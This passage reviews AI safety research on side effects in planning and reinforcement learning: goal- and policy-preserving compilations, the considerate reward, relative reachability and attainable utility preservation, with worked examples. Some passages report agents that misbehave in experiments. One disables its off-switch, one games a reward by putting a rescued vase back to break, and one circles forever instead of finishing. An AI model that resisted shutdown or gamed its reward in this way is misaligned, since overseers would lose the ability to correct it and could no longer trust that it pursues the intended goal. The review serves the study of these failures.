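- in floortile they are robots that paint floor tiles and cannot stand on a painted tile;
- in storage they are hoists that move crates from containers into depots.

The problems are small, each with two to four goal-agent pairs and three to eight goal-plan pairs, all with weight 1. The table gives the number of side effects on other agents for ordinary planning, for minimising changed fluents ("least change"), and for the compilation that targets the side effect being counted.

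| Problem | Goal side effects: ordinary | least change | goal-preserving | Policy side effects: ordinary | least change | policy-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| zeno-a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| zeno-b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| zeno-c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| floortile-a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| floortile-b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| floortile-c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
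| storage-a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| storage-b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| storage-c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The evidence on goal side effects is thin because ordinary planning caused them in only three of the ten problems. In wildlife, the goal-preserving plan reduced them from three to one, while the least-change plan left all three animal goals blocked. In storage-c and floortile-c, the least-change plan did as well as the goal-preserving plan.

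A plan that changes less can, however, do more harm to other agents. In Floortile-a, the least-change plan cut the number of changed fluents from 6 to 2 but made a goal unreachable that the ordinary plan had left reachable. One possible explanation is that a robot returned to its starting tile, which removed a change from the count, and blocked the only passage between the painted tiles.

Over the ten problems, ordinary plans caused 40 policy side effects, least-change plans 33 and policy-preserving plans 11. Two problems, zeno-c and storage-c, had no improvement, so an acting agent sometimes cannot reach its own goal without disrupting as many of the others' plans as an ordinary plan would.

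Klassen and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept and warn that the number of side effects depends heavily on how a domain is built, such as how many actions are irreversible. They also chose domains where agents could interfere significantly with one another. The results therefore show that the compilations work as intended, but not how much harm they would prevent in a typical environment.

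### The cost in computing time

Ordinary planning took about half a second on every problem. In wildlife, finding a policy-preserving plan took 6.5 seconds, a fluent-preserving plan 20.2 seconds and a goal-preserving plan 38 seconds. The slowest of the ten problems in the table was floortile-c, where goal-preserving planning took 97.2 seconds. The longer times are expected, because the planner has to find plans for the other agents too.

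These times are not strictly comparable, though, because the researchers had to use two planners. LM-Cut solved the ordinary problems and the fluent- and policy-preserving versions. The goal-preserving version copies and restores states with conditional effects, which change a fluent only if some condition holds, and for these they switched to LAMA. LAMA normally finds a plan quickly and then looks for better ones, so they let it run until it had finished.

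The program that does the rewriting also adds computation. It first grounds the problem, replacing a general action such as "hoist h lifts crate c from place p" with a separate action for every combination of hoist, crate and place. To test how this scales, Klassen and colleagues made two larger versions of storage-c by duplicating every object except the agents, once in storage-c2 and twice in storage-c3. The extra objects were irrelevant to the task.

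| Time in seconds | storage-c | storage-c2 | storage-c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary planning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| goal-preserving: rewriting | 0.9 | 10.1 | 48.5 |
| goal-preserving: planning | 16.2 | 21.0 | 53.7 |
| policy-preserving: rewriting | 0.9 | 10.0 | 50.3 |
| policy-preserving: planning | 5.7 | 48.8 | 159.3 |

Tripling the number of objects made the rewriting take more than fifty times as long, although the side effects were the same. Ordinary planning did not slow down, which suggests that much of the delay is avoidable. Klassen and colleagues propose either a smarter form of grounding or a lifted compilation, which would rewrite the general actions directly and leave the planner to fill in the specific objects.

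### Faster methods since 2022

*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents lifted methods for a related problem. They compile away constraints on the states that a plan passes through, such as safety requirements and the order of tasks, without grounding the problem first. The methods target problems with many objects and with actions that involve many objects at once, which is where Klassen and colleagues' program slows down. But these constraints only rule plans out, so they can't replace a side effect score, which is needed to compare plans that all do some harm.

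The closest follow-up, *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025), considers only changed facts. It minimises a weighted sum of action costs and the number of fluents that differ between the initial and final states. Including action costs fills a gap in the fluent-preserving compilation, which ignores the cost of the acting agent's plan. In one satellite-scheduling problem, the lowest-cost plan, at 9, changed eight fluents, while a plan with a cost of 12 changed only three.

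Pozanco and colleagues offer two compilations. The "lazy" one checks every fluent at the end, much as Klassen and colleagues do. The "eager" one adds a penalty to each original action equal to the number of fluents it moves away from their initial values, and needs no bookkeeping actions. Given half an hour per task, an ordinary planner solved 948 of 1,847 benchmark tasks. With the eager compilation it solved between 863 and 893, depending on the weight given to changes, and with the lazy one only 123 to 138. Their lazy version leaves the order of the checks open, so Keyder and Geffner's fixed order might improve that figure. Even so, the result is a bad sign for any method that checks all the fluents at the end.

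The eager version is fast but less accurate, because it counts changes that a later action reverses. In the screwdriver example, taking the screwdriver moves two fluents away from their initial values, and putting up the shelf moves a third. Returning the screwdriver restores the first two, but the eager version still counts them. If each action and each change adds 1 to a plan's total, the plan that keeps the screwdriver totals 5 and the plan that returns it totals 6. The planner minimises this total, so it keeps the screwdriver. Under the lazy version it would return the screwdriver, because that plan totals only 4. The eager version can favour plans that make less mess in the first place, but it gives no reason to clean up afterwards, so cleaning up oil would not lower the total for the truck's plan.

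Neither of these papers computes what other agents can still do, so goal- and policy-preserving planning benefit only indirectly.

### Learned models

Faster methods would matter most if planners began to use large models learned from data. Klassen and colleagues argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that such models make incomplete goals more likely. Someone who writes a model by hand has to think about the environment and may notice the vase, whereas someone who receives a finished model skips this step. They may also misunderstand a fluent, for instance by misjudging how small an object has to be for *small* to apply. More untrained people may set goals, and programs may turn everyday instructions into goals. Both changes would make people more likely to expect a planner to fill the gaps with common sense.

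The compilations can only account for effects that the model represents and predicts correctly. Klassen and colleagues therefore want learning methods to capture more effects of an action than any one task needs. This would let a planner account for more side effects, but the models would be larger, and the storage-c results suggest that the current program would handle them badly.

Large models also make it harder to list other agents' goals. Klassen and colleagues wrote each list by hand in their experiments. They suggest that a system could instead learn likely goals from data, or draw on a general collection of human preferences and social norms. They also point to two methods that consult users. A 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh asks users which features of the environment are safe to change, and a 2012 method by Nguyen and others produces several different plans and lets the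 user choose. A user who knows about the vase could reject the plan that breaks it, even if the model has no fluent for vases. However, comparing plans every time a robot fetches something would take too much effort.

Progress on any of this would be hard to measure at present, because standard planning benchmarks can't be used to tell a considerate plan from a harmful one. They are built on the assumption that the goal contains everything anyone wants. Klassen and colleagues call for safety benchmarks in symbolic planning like those that already exist for reinforcement learning. They also suggest that a system could track side effects while it carries out a plan, as well as checking that the goal is still reachable.

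### Agents that act at the same time

The compilations assume that all other agents wait until the acting agent has finished, so even with a perfect model and a complete list, they miss any harm that the acting agent causes and then undoes before it finishes.

Social laws, which restrict all the agents in advance, can cover agents that act in parallel. *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions*, by Tuisov, Mishlyakov and colleagues, continues a line of work that also uses compilation. That work rewrites the problem so that an ordinary planner can check whether a law guarantees every agent its goal regardless of what the others do. This requires a designer who can impose rules on everyone, and each agent's goal must be known beforehand. In Klassen and colleagues' setting, the acting agent can choose only its own plan and has to guess what the others will want.

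## The considerate reward: giving weight to what others can still obtain

The side effect scores from symbolic planning leave out partial losses and the acting agent's own costs. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues account for both by adding other agents' value functions to the acting agent's reward, where they are weighed directly against its own costs.

If r₁ is the acting agent's original reward, its considerate reward for reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s is

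- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal;
- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′), if s′ is terminal.

A terminal state is one the agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing more, such as the state after it has gone out of the door. F(s′) is a single number that measures how well the others can expect to do from then on. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called the caring coefficients. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 restores the original objective, while α₁ = 0 makes the agent indifferent to its own rewards. The extra term is added only at the end, which suits the sequential arrangement because the agent can keep the screwdriver for any length of time, provided it returns it before leaving.

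To compute F, the acting agent needs a finite set of value functions that others might have, with a probability P(V) for each. How it could obtain them is a separate problem. The designer doesn't have to decide how many other agents there are. Three value functions could belong to three agents or represent three guesses about one agent, and a single value function could average over a whole group. If the next agent may start somewhere other than where the acting agent stopped, V(s′) can average over the likely starting points.

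### Expected value, worst case and losses only

Alamdari and colleagues give three definitions of F:

- the expected form, F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′);
- the worst-case form, F(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0;
- the capped form, F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state.

Suppose three agents will use a workshop later, and their values at the start are −4, −4 and −10. Under plan A, the acting agent moves the tools closer to the first two agents, changing the values to −1, −1 and −12. Under plan B, it puts everything back where it was, leaving the others' values unchanged but earning one point less reward for itself than under plan A. Each value function has probability 1/3, α₁ = 1, and there is no discounting.

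| Form | F after plan A | F after plan B | When the acting agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected | −4.67 | −6 | never, for any α₂ ≥ 0 |
| worst-case | −12 | −10 | if α₂ > 0.5 |
| capped | −6.67 | −6 | if α₂ > 1.5 |

In the expected form, the first two agents' gains of three points each outweigh the third agent's loss of two. The worst-case form counts only the third agent, so plan B is better by two points, which outweighs its extra cost of one point to the acting agent once α₂ exceeds 0.5. The capped form gives no credit for improving on the start, so it counts the first two agents at −4 under both plans. Only the third agent's loss then separates the plans. That loss averages two thirds of a point, so avoiding it outweighs the extra cost only when α₂ exceeds 1.5.

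Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a doll in a small gridworld. Six agents have separate entry points, and each wants to play with the doll and then leave by its own entrance, losing one point per step. The acting agent goes first, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, and considers the other value functions equally likely. With its original reward, it walks off with the doll. The best policy under the expected form leaves the doll as close as possible to most of the agents, and under the worst-case form it leaves the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. Under the capped form, the doll stays where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. Their workshop paper reported the same placements with α₂ = 5, so in this environment the choice of form mattered more than doubling the weight.

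The worst-case form is meant for avoiding rare disasters, but it ignores probability. A value function with a probability of one in a thousand counts as much as one with a probability of 90 percent, so if a designer includes an unlikely but very demanding agent, that agent determines F. The worst-case form also differs from giving priority to the worst-off agent. For that purpose, Alamdari and colleagues suggest computing each agent's expected value first and then taking the lowest, so that an unlikely guess about one agent can't determine the result.

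### The starting point as a reference

The expected and worst-case forms can reward the acting agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm. In one of the kitchen experiments, an agent that didn't need the oven switched it on so that the next agent could start baking two steps sooner. The capped form removes this incentive by treating the initial state as the reference state. Other agents can still benefit if what they need happens to suit the acting agent, but the acting agent will not give up any of its own reward to help them.

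How well the cap works depends on how the designer divides up the value functions. If a single value function averages over the three workshop agents, plan A raises it from −6 to −4.67, so the capped form registers no harm and the acting agent chooses plan A whatever the weight. Separate value functions prevent one agent's gain from offsetting another's loss, but a gain can still offset a loss to the same agent. Alamdari and colleagues note that the best policy may involve causing harm and doing just enough good to make up for it. A robot could break a neighbour's gate and then mow the lawn until the neighbour's expected value was back where it started.

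The initial state is also a poor reference when the environment changes on its own. Suppose a delivery of fresh food would have made the next cook better off than at the start, but the acting agent sends the driver away. The next cook's value stays at its old level, so the capped form registers no loss. The capped form also gives the acting agent an incentive to get the last eggs back if someone else has taken them, a weakness that Amodei and colleagues found in penalties on change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* avoids using the starting state as a reference for a similar reason. Its penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that same step and counts only reductions in estimated value. Doing nothing therefore incurs no penalty, and the agent is not penalized repeatedly for the effects of a single action.

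Rewarding only the avoidance of harm may also reduce useful help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on large language models could do each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty for such harm cut the harmful share of the "trap" favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. But the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success rate of those asking for help fell by the same amount. This penalty differs from the capped form, so the numbers don't carry over, but the experiment shows that an agent can reduce harm partly by cooperating less. In the same experiment, automatic feedback on downstream errors seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

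### Different weights for different agents

A single α₂ treats everyone in the distribution alike, apart from their probabilities. To distinguish between agents, Alamdari and colleagues number them from 1 to n, with the acting agent as agent 1, and give each its own caring coefficient αᵢ. The final payment becomes

γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′),

where Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess at agent i's value function. The inner sum is what agent i can expect, and the outer sum adds up these expectations with their weights. Agent 1 may appear in the sum too, if the acting agent has future tasks of its own.

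The researchers tested this in a gridworld with a garden. Three agents enter one at a time and walk from the same corner to an exit, losing one point per step. Agent 2 owns a garden that lies on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1 each, and the researchers vary the weight on agent 2:

| Weight on agent 2 | What the acting agent does |
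|---|---|
| 0 | walks through the garden |
| 1 | takes the longer path around it |
| 10 | builds a fence around it, at a cost of 50 points |

The fence keeps agent 3 from taking the short path through the flowers. With a weight of 1, preventing that is worth 20 points to the acting agent, much less than the 50 it loses by building the fence. With a weight of 10, it is worth 200, which easily outweighs both the 50 points and agent 3's longer walk. The switch to building the fence should come slightly above a weight of 2.5, depending on the length of the detour. Agent 3 has no say in whether it must take this detour. If every agent's points counted equally, the fence would be a net loss, since the acting agent loses 50 points and agent 3 walks some extra steps to save agent 2 only 20 points.

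A weight in this formula is therefore an exchange rate between one agent's points and another's, which makes sense only if their rewards are on comparable scales. The weights can also be negative. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could use negative weights to train an agent that deliberately makes others worse off, and that separate coefficients could make unfair treatment systematic as easily as fair treatment.

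*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* suggests two other ways to set the weights. A group can use a voting method to combine its members' value functions into one, or the designer can use a generalised Gini function, which gives larger weights to agents with lower expected values. In the workshop example, suppose the worst-off agent gets a weight of w and the other two share the remaining 1 − w. Plan A then scores −1 − 11w and plan B scores −4 − 6w, so plan B is better for the others only if w is more than 0.6. A weight of 1/3 gives the expected form, a weight of 1 gives the worst-case form, and weights in between give compromises between the two.

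Later work on AI agents and human power also calls for aversion to inequality. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI agents should promote people's ability to pursue many different goals, using a total that gives extra weight to the least powerful and to bad outcomes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes one of the requirements precise with the Pigou–Dalton axiom from economics, which says that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must increase the total. The expected form with equal probabilities fails the same test on values, because moving a point from one agent to another leaves the average unchanged. The worst-case form changes only if the point goes to the worst-off agent. A generalised Gini function passes if its weights fall strictly from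 the worst-off agent to the best-off.

### Counting the skills that others can still use

Listing what others can do is sometimes easier than estimating how much reward they expect. For such cases, Alamdari and colleagues use options, which in reinforcement learning describe behaviour that lasts several steps. An option has an initiation set (the states where an agent can start it), a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. For example, "fetch a package" could be an option available only to an agent that can get the key to the mail room.

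The acting agent needs only the initiation sets and the probability P(I) that the next option anyone tries will have initiation set I. F(s′) is the total probability of the sets that contain s′, which is the chance that the next agent can start the option it tries. If all options are equally likely, F is proportional to the number that others can still start. To focus on side effects, the designer can list only options that were available at the beginning, so that the acting agent gets credit for preserving skills but not for creating new ones. This resembles the policy side effect score from symbolic planning, but it checks only whether an agent can start a skill, which may still fail halfway.

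The mail-room study shows how the weight limits the number of points the acting agent will give up for others. The agent has to pick up a key, collect a package, and leave the key in one of three places, losing one point per step. Five other agents, A to E, are equally likely to need the key next, but they don't all have access to the same rooms.

| α₂ | Where the acting agent leaves the key | Agents who can get it | Share |
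|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest place | C, D | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C, D | 80% |
| 25 | Common Area, far away | all five | 100% |

With α₂ = 1, moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 would add only 0.4 to the reward, which is less than the penalty for a single step. With α₂ = 5, the same move is worth two steps, but going on to the Common Area would be worth only one more. With α₂ = 25, going on to the Common Area is worth five steps. Agent E, who can enter neither room, can therefore get the key only at the highest of the three weights. If E needed the key more urgently than the others, the equal probabilities would not reflect this, and the designer would have to give E's option a larger weight.

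Weights on options can also be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a deer can eat the plants in a vegetable garden, and an acting agent that puts a negative weight on this option may build a fence to keep the deer out.

Alamdari and colleagues also propose combining the two approaches by giving each option a value function. An option that others can start then adds P · V(s′) to the acting agent's reward, while one they cannot start adds nothing. This works if the values are positive. But if agents lose a point per step, as in all of these gridworlds, a useful option might have a value of −5, and the acting agent would get a higher reward by blocking it. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a large enough reward for completing the task, or subtract the value of being unable to start it.

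### What more caring costs

Alamdari and colleagues use Craft-World, a gridworld loosely based on Minecraft, to test what happens as the weight on others increases. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in the factory, and leave. There is only one key, so the second agent can't make a box if the first takes it away. The first agent can also bring extra wood and a second hammer to the factory. An agent loses one point for each step, and the first loses 12 more for leaving the extra wood there.

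As in their other sequential value-function studies, the researchers first trained the other agent alone to get its fixed policy and value function. They then used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, to train the first agent with the expected form of the considerate reward. They did this for 700 values of α₂ between 0 and 7.

With a weight of 0, the first agent leaves with the key. With even a small positive weight, it drops the key at a storage point on its way out, which lets the second agent finish its task with little or no loss of reward to the first. As the weight increases, the first agent leaves the key closer to the second agent's entrance and eventually carries the extra materials to the factory. This helps the second agent slightly, but it lowers the first agent's reward so much that the average reward of the two falls.

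The fall in the average follows from the formula. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, no discounting and one known value function, the first agent's total considerate reward is its own return plus the second agent's, so the policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the two agents' combined return. If α₂ is higher, the first agent will accept a loss of more than one point to give the second agent one, so the combined return can only stay the same or fall. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a real robot would give others too much weight, but it does show that a designer who wants the largest total should not simply raise the weight to be safe.

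A version for agents that act at the same time makes these exchange rates easy to read. Here Alamdari and colleagues add a share of the others' expected reward at every step, instead of one payment at the end:

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′),

where rᵢⱼ is the j-th guess at agent i's reward function. The acting agent now needs to know the others' rewards rather than their value functions. It also has a reason not to keep a shared tool all day, since the others lose points while they wait. If the payments continue until everyone has finished, the same formula covers the sequential arrangement as well.

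In the test, both agents start at the same door of Craft-World with one key between them. The second agent follows a fixed policy and loses 100 points if it fails to make a box.

| Weight α₂ on the second agent | Acting agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The acting agent loses one point by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. Above a weight of 1, the acting agent lets the second agent use the key first and waits to get it back. The acting agent then loses eight points and the second agent gains eight, so the total stays the same. The lower threshold depends heavily on the 100-point penalty for failure, which the researchers chose.

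The acting agent learns to return the key so readily because its reward already includes the effect on the other agent. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards show how hard it can be to learn to share a key without such a reward. In their gridworld, two agents each have a locked door and share a single key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn 1 more if both doors open, so each has a selfish reason to drop the key after using it. Yet with every learning algorithm they first tried, including several designed for cooperation, the agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Simple policy-gradient agents, which adjust their action probabilities directly, learned to share once they received a record of their own last actions, though not reliably. The task is also harder than Craft-World because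 the agents see only nearby cells and learn at the same time. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty is learning what the key is worth to the other agent, which the considerate reward takes as given.

### An incentive never to finish

Adding the others' prospects to the acting agent's reward when it finishes can discourage it from finishing. Suppose it is one step from the exit, each step gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The next agent's value is −4 whatever the acting agent does, and its weight α₂ is 5. Leaving gives the acting agent a return of −1 + 0.9 · 5 · (−4) = −19, while walking in circles forever gives −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The agent therefore never leaves, even though leaving would harm nobody.

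The capped form doesn't help either, because it still penalizes the agent for the next agent's starting value of −4. A designer could subtract the starting values, so that F measured only the losses and a harmless exit added no extra penalty. Leaving would then give −1, so the agent would leave. But an agent that had already done serious damage could still gain by delaying the penalty.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the problem does not arise for the expected form under three conditions:

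- there is no discounting (γ = 1);
- the original reward r₁ is negative on every step before the end;
- at least one policy is certain to finish eventually, whatever state it starts from.

Any policy that is optimal for the considerate reward then finishes with probability 1. Suppose an optimal policy had some chance of never finishing from a certain state. There are finitely many states and actions, so each step carries at least some fixed penalty, and the penalties in an endless run add up to infinity. Even a small chance of such a run makes the policy's expected value −∞. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite expected total penalty and a finite final reward, however bad. It therefore does better, so the first policy can't have been optimal.

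They modelled this on a theorem by Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to guarantee that an agent would reach the goal its user had set. Illanes and colleagues also explain that the conditions matter because, with discounting, an agent may prefer a small penalty forever to a large one now. A time limit can have the same effect even without discounting. In the example above, an agent with ten steps left would lose ten points by waiting for the time to run out, but 21 by leaving.

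The proof assumes only that the reward added at the end is finite, so it also works for the worst-case and capped forms. It requires α₁ to be positive, since an agent that gives its own reward no weight loses nothing by waiting forever. The others' values must also be finite, unlike the next cook's value in the undiscounted kitchen once the food has spoiled. If every way of finishing leaves someone without a finite value, the agent does no better by finishing than by continuing forever. The designer can avoid this by setting a fixed penalty for failure, like the 100 points in Craft-World, but the size of that penalty then also determines how much effort the acting agent will make to prevent failure.

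## Preserving one's own abilities compared with preserving other agents' abilities

The acting agent needs value functions for the other agents in its environment to compute the considerate reward. Earlier measures of side effects didn't require them. Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method all give an agent a reason to preserve its own abilities. They protect other agents only because everyone depends on the same environment. If a robot breaks a vase, neither the robot nor anyone else can put flowers in it.

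### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty β · d(s; s′) from the agent's reward at each step. Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a reference state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the best route. This reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

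d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. If the agent can repair the vase, the loss of reachability is smaller but not zero, because repairs take time. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the reference state. Breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred more would add no penalty. The simple penalty also failed in the box-pushing gridworld. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, it ends up on the far side and can't restore the starting state, so the penalty didn't deter it from pushing the box into a corner, where it stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

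The choice of reference state matters most when others are present. In another of the researchers' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the reference was the starting state, the meal counted as a loss of every state that still contained the sushi, so the agent took the dish off the belt. When the reference was the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, the sushi disappeared either way, so the agent left it alone. The person then got to eat, but only because the agent did not cause the sushi to disappear, since the calculation did not include their hunger.

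Measuring side effects against what would happen if the agent did nothing also causes problems. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that for an agent driving along a winding road, doing nothing always means a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

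### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent can expect under Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and then does its best for Rᵢ. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward falls by λ times this penalty, divided by a scaling term such as Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). With one auxiliary reward function for each state, the measure comes close to relative reachability.

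The argument for having an agent preserve its own abilities starts with designers who give the agent a reward function, see what goes wrong and correct the function. The correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something that the right objective requires. Nobody knows the right objective in advance, but the abilities to achieve different objectives tend to be gained or lost together. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to achieve many arbitrary objectives will therefore probably stay able to achieve the right one.

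To test this, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random in five small gridworlds, and as few as five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. In one gridworld, a person paces back and forth across the agent's route. An ordinary agent bumped into the person, while the agent with the penalty avoided them. The simulation removes the person on contact, so after a collision the agent can no longer reach any state that contains them. This is presumably why a penalty based on random rewards discourages collisions, and the penalty would protect a moving trolley in the same way.

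Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also counts gains in ability. Turner and colleagues wanted the agent to accept being switched off. An agent that disables its off-switch can do more than one that has been shut down, so penalizing only losses doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch. In their test, the version that counted only losses disabled the switch, and the full version with a model of the environment did not. A version that learned without such a model also disabled it at ordinary penalty strengths, because it compared only one step ahead and missed most of the delayed effect.

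### The future-task method

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive their reward from a simple assumption: side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. Each possible future task i is to reach a particular goal state, with a reward of 1 on arrival. F(i) is the probability of the task, and Vᵢ\*(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is now the number of steps the agent needs to reach that goal from s. The agent receives an auxiliary reward of

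β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ\*(s),

where D(s) is 1 in a terminal state and 1 − γ in any other. They interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the current task stops at that step and the next one begins.

In this basic form, the agent again has a reason to take the sushi. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, for the same length of time. Both agents then set out for the future goal, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one n′, the reward comes after whichever number is larger. In a deterministic environment its value is therefore

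γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γ^n′).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the imaginary agent needs three steps to reach the goal. If the real agent has made the goal harder to reach and needs five steps, the value falls from 0.73 to 0.59. If it has made the goal easier to reach and needs one step, the value stays at 0.73. Relative reachability's penalty for this goal is γ^n′ minus this value, or γ^n′ − min(γⁿ, γ^n′). The agent cannot influence γ^n′, so both methods give it the same incentives.

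Without the default policy, the agent took the sushi in every test episode. With the policy, it left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in three other gridworlds. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation handled the puzzle but caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the auxiliary reward.

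### A special case of the considerate reward

The future-task method inspired the considerate reward, and Alamdari and colleagues show how closely the two are related. Without a reference state, the future-task agent's total reward for a step that ends in s′ is

- r₁(s, a, s′) + β(1 − γ) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ\*(s′), if s′ is not terminal;
- r₁(s, a, s′) + β · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ\*(s′), if s′ is terminal.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra term in the first line disappears, and the agent receives its ordinary reward until the end, then a single reward for what remains possible. The expected form of the considerate reward has the same structure. The two rewards are equal if α₁ = 1, α₂ = β, and the probability P(V) of each value function is the sum of the probabilities F(i) of the future tasks with that value function. Every V in the distribution is then the acting agent's own value function.

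The version with a separate caring coefficient for each agent gives the same result if α₁ = 1 and every other agent has a weight of 0. In that case β must be 1, because α₁ covers both the acting agent's present reward and its future tasks.

The considerate reward is more general because its value functions can belong to agents who have different actions available, who don't act optimally, or who care about more than reaching a goal. But the equality holds only without discounting, whereas Krakovna and colleagues define their method for γ below 1. At γ = 1, the value of a future task is the probability that the agent can ever complete it, so delays no longer reduce it. With discounting, the future-task agent also receives part of its reward at every step, which the sequential considerate reward does not provide.

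The capped form corresponds to the version with the imaginary agent. It uses min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. In a deterministic environment, the future-task method uses the same expression but replaces s₀ with its own reference state. With the settings above, the two rewards are therefore equal if the reference state is the initial state. This is the case when the environment stays the same while the agent does nothing, but not in the sushi restaurant.

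When outcomes are random, the expected future-task reward can differ from the smaller of the two states' values. Suppose that from either the real or the reference state, an agent has an even chance of reaching a goal at once and otherwise never reaches it. Both values are 1/2, so the smaller is also 1/2. But the future-task method gives a reward only if both agents, one starting from each state, reach the goal. If their outcomes are independent, the chance of this is 1/4.

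### Four scenarios in the kitchen

Using an own-ability measure amounts to assuming that all other agents have the same body and needs as the acting agent. Alamdari and colleagues tested this assumption in their kitchen simulation with three kinds of acting agent. The first used only its original reward. The second used the expected form of the considerate reward with α₁ = α₂ = 1. The third used the same formula, but with the values that the acting agent would obtain if it did the next agent's task itself.

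The table lists the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next agent. Each count is relative to the steps that agent would have needed from the initial state without considering anyone else.

| Scenario | Original reward | Own abilities | Considerate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, never finishes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, never finishes | 1, never finishes | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, never finishes | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
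| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad (the open fridge) and Cookies (the preheated oven), the next agent has no special needs. So an acting agent that imagines doing the next task itself has the same reasons to close the fridge and switch on the oven as one that considers the next agent.

The Peanut example shows the difference. Cooking contaminates the kitchen. The acting agent has no allergies, so one step of cleaning is enough for it to cook again. The next cook has allergies and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. If the acting agent preserves only its own abilities, it stops after cleaning, and the next cook can't make anything. A considerate agent takes the second step so that the next cook can use the kitchen.

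In Salt, the next cook can't finish unless the salt is back on the shelves. The acting agent is tall and, when it considers only its own future, may choose the top shelf, so the next cook, who is shorter, needs one more step. Putting the salt within the shorter cook's reach takes the acting agent no longer, so when it considered only its own future, it was probably indifferent between the shelves.

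The doll experiment shows the same bias on a larger scale. The agent that preserved its own abilities left the doll at its own entrance, where it could easily reach the doll if it ever returned, even though five others also wanted to play with it.

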